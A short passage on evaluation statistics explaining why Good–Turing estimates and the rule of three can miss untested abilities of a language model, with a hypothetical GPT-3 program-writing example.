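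The estimate also requires that observations come from one unchanging source. A prompt search that concentrates on whatever worked last time breaks this condition, because it produces many variations on its early finds and few kinds that appear only once. The estimate can then be close to zero while whole areas remain unexplored. An evaluator should therefore calculate it from a random sample of conversations, not from the search's own archive.

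Even a perfect random sample contains no information about an ability that none of its prompts call on. Suppose somebody had collected 10,000 uses of GPT-3 before anyone prompted it with a docstring. The rule of three would have given a correct upper bound on how often such uses produced a working program, and Good–Turing would have correctly estimated the chance that the next one showed something new. Both figures could have been close to zero even though GPT-3 could already write programs.
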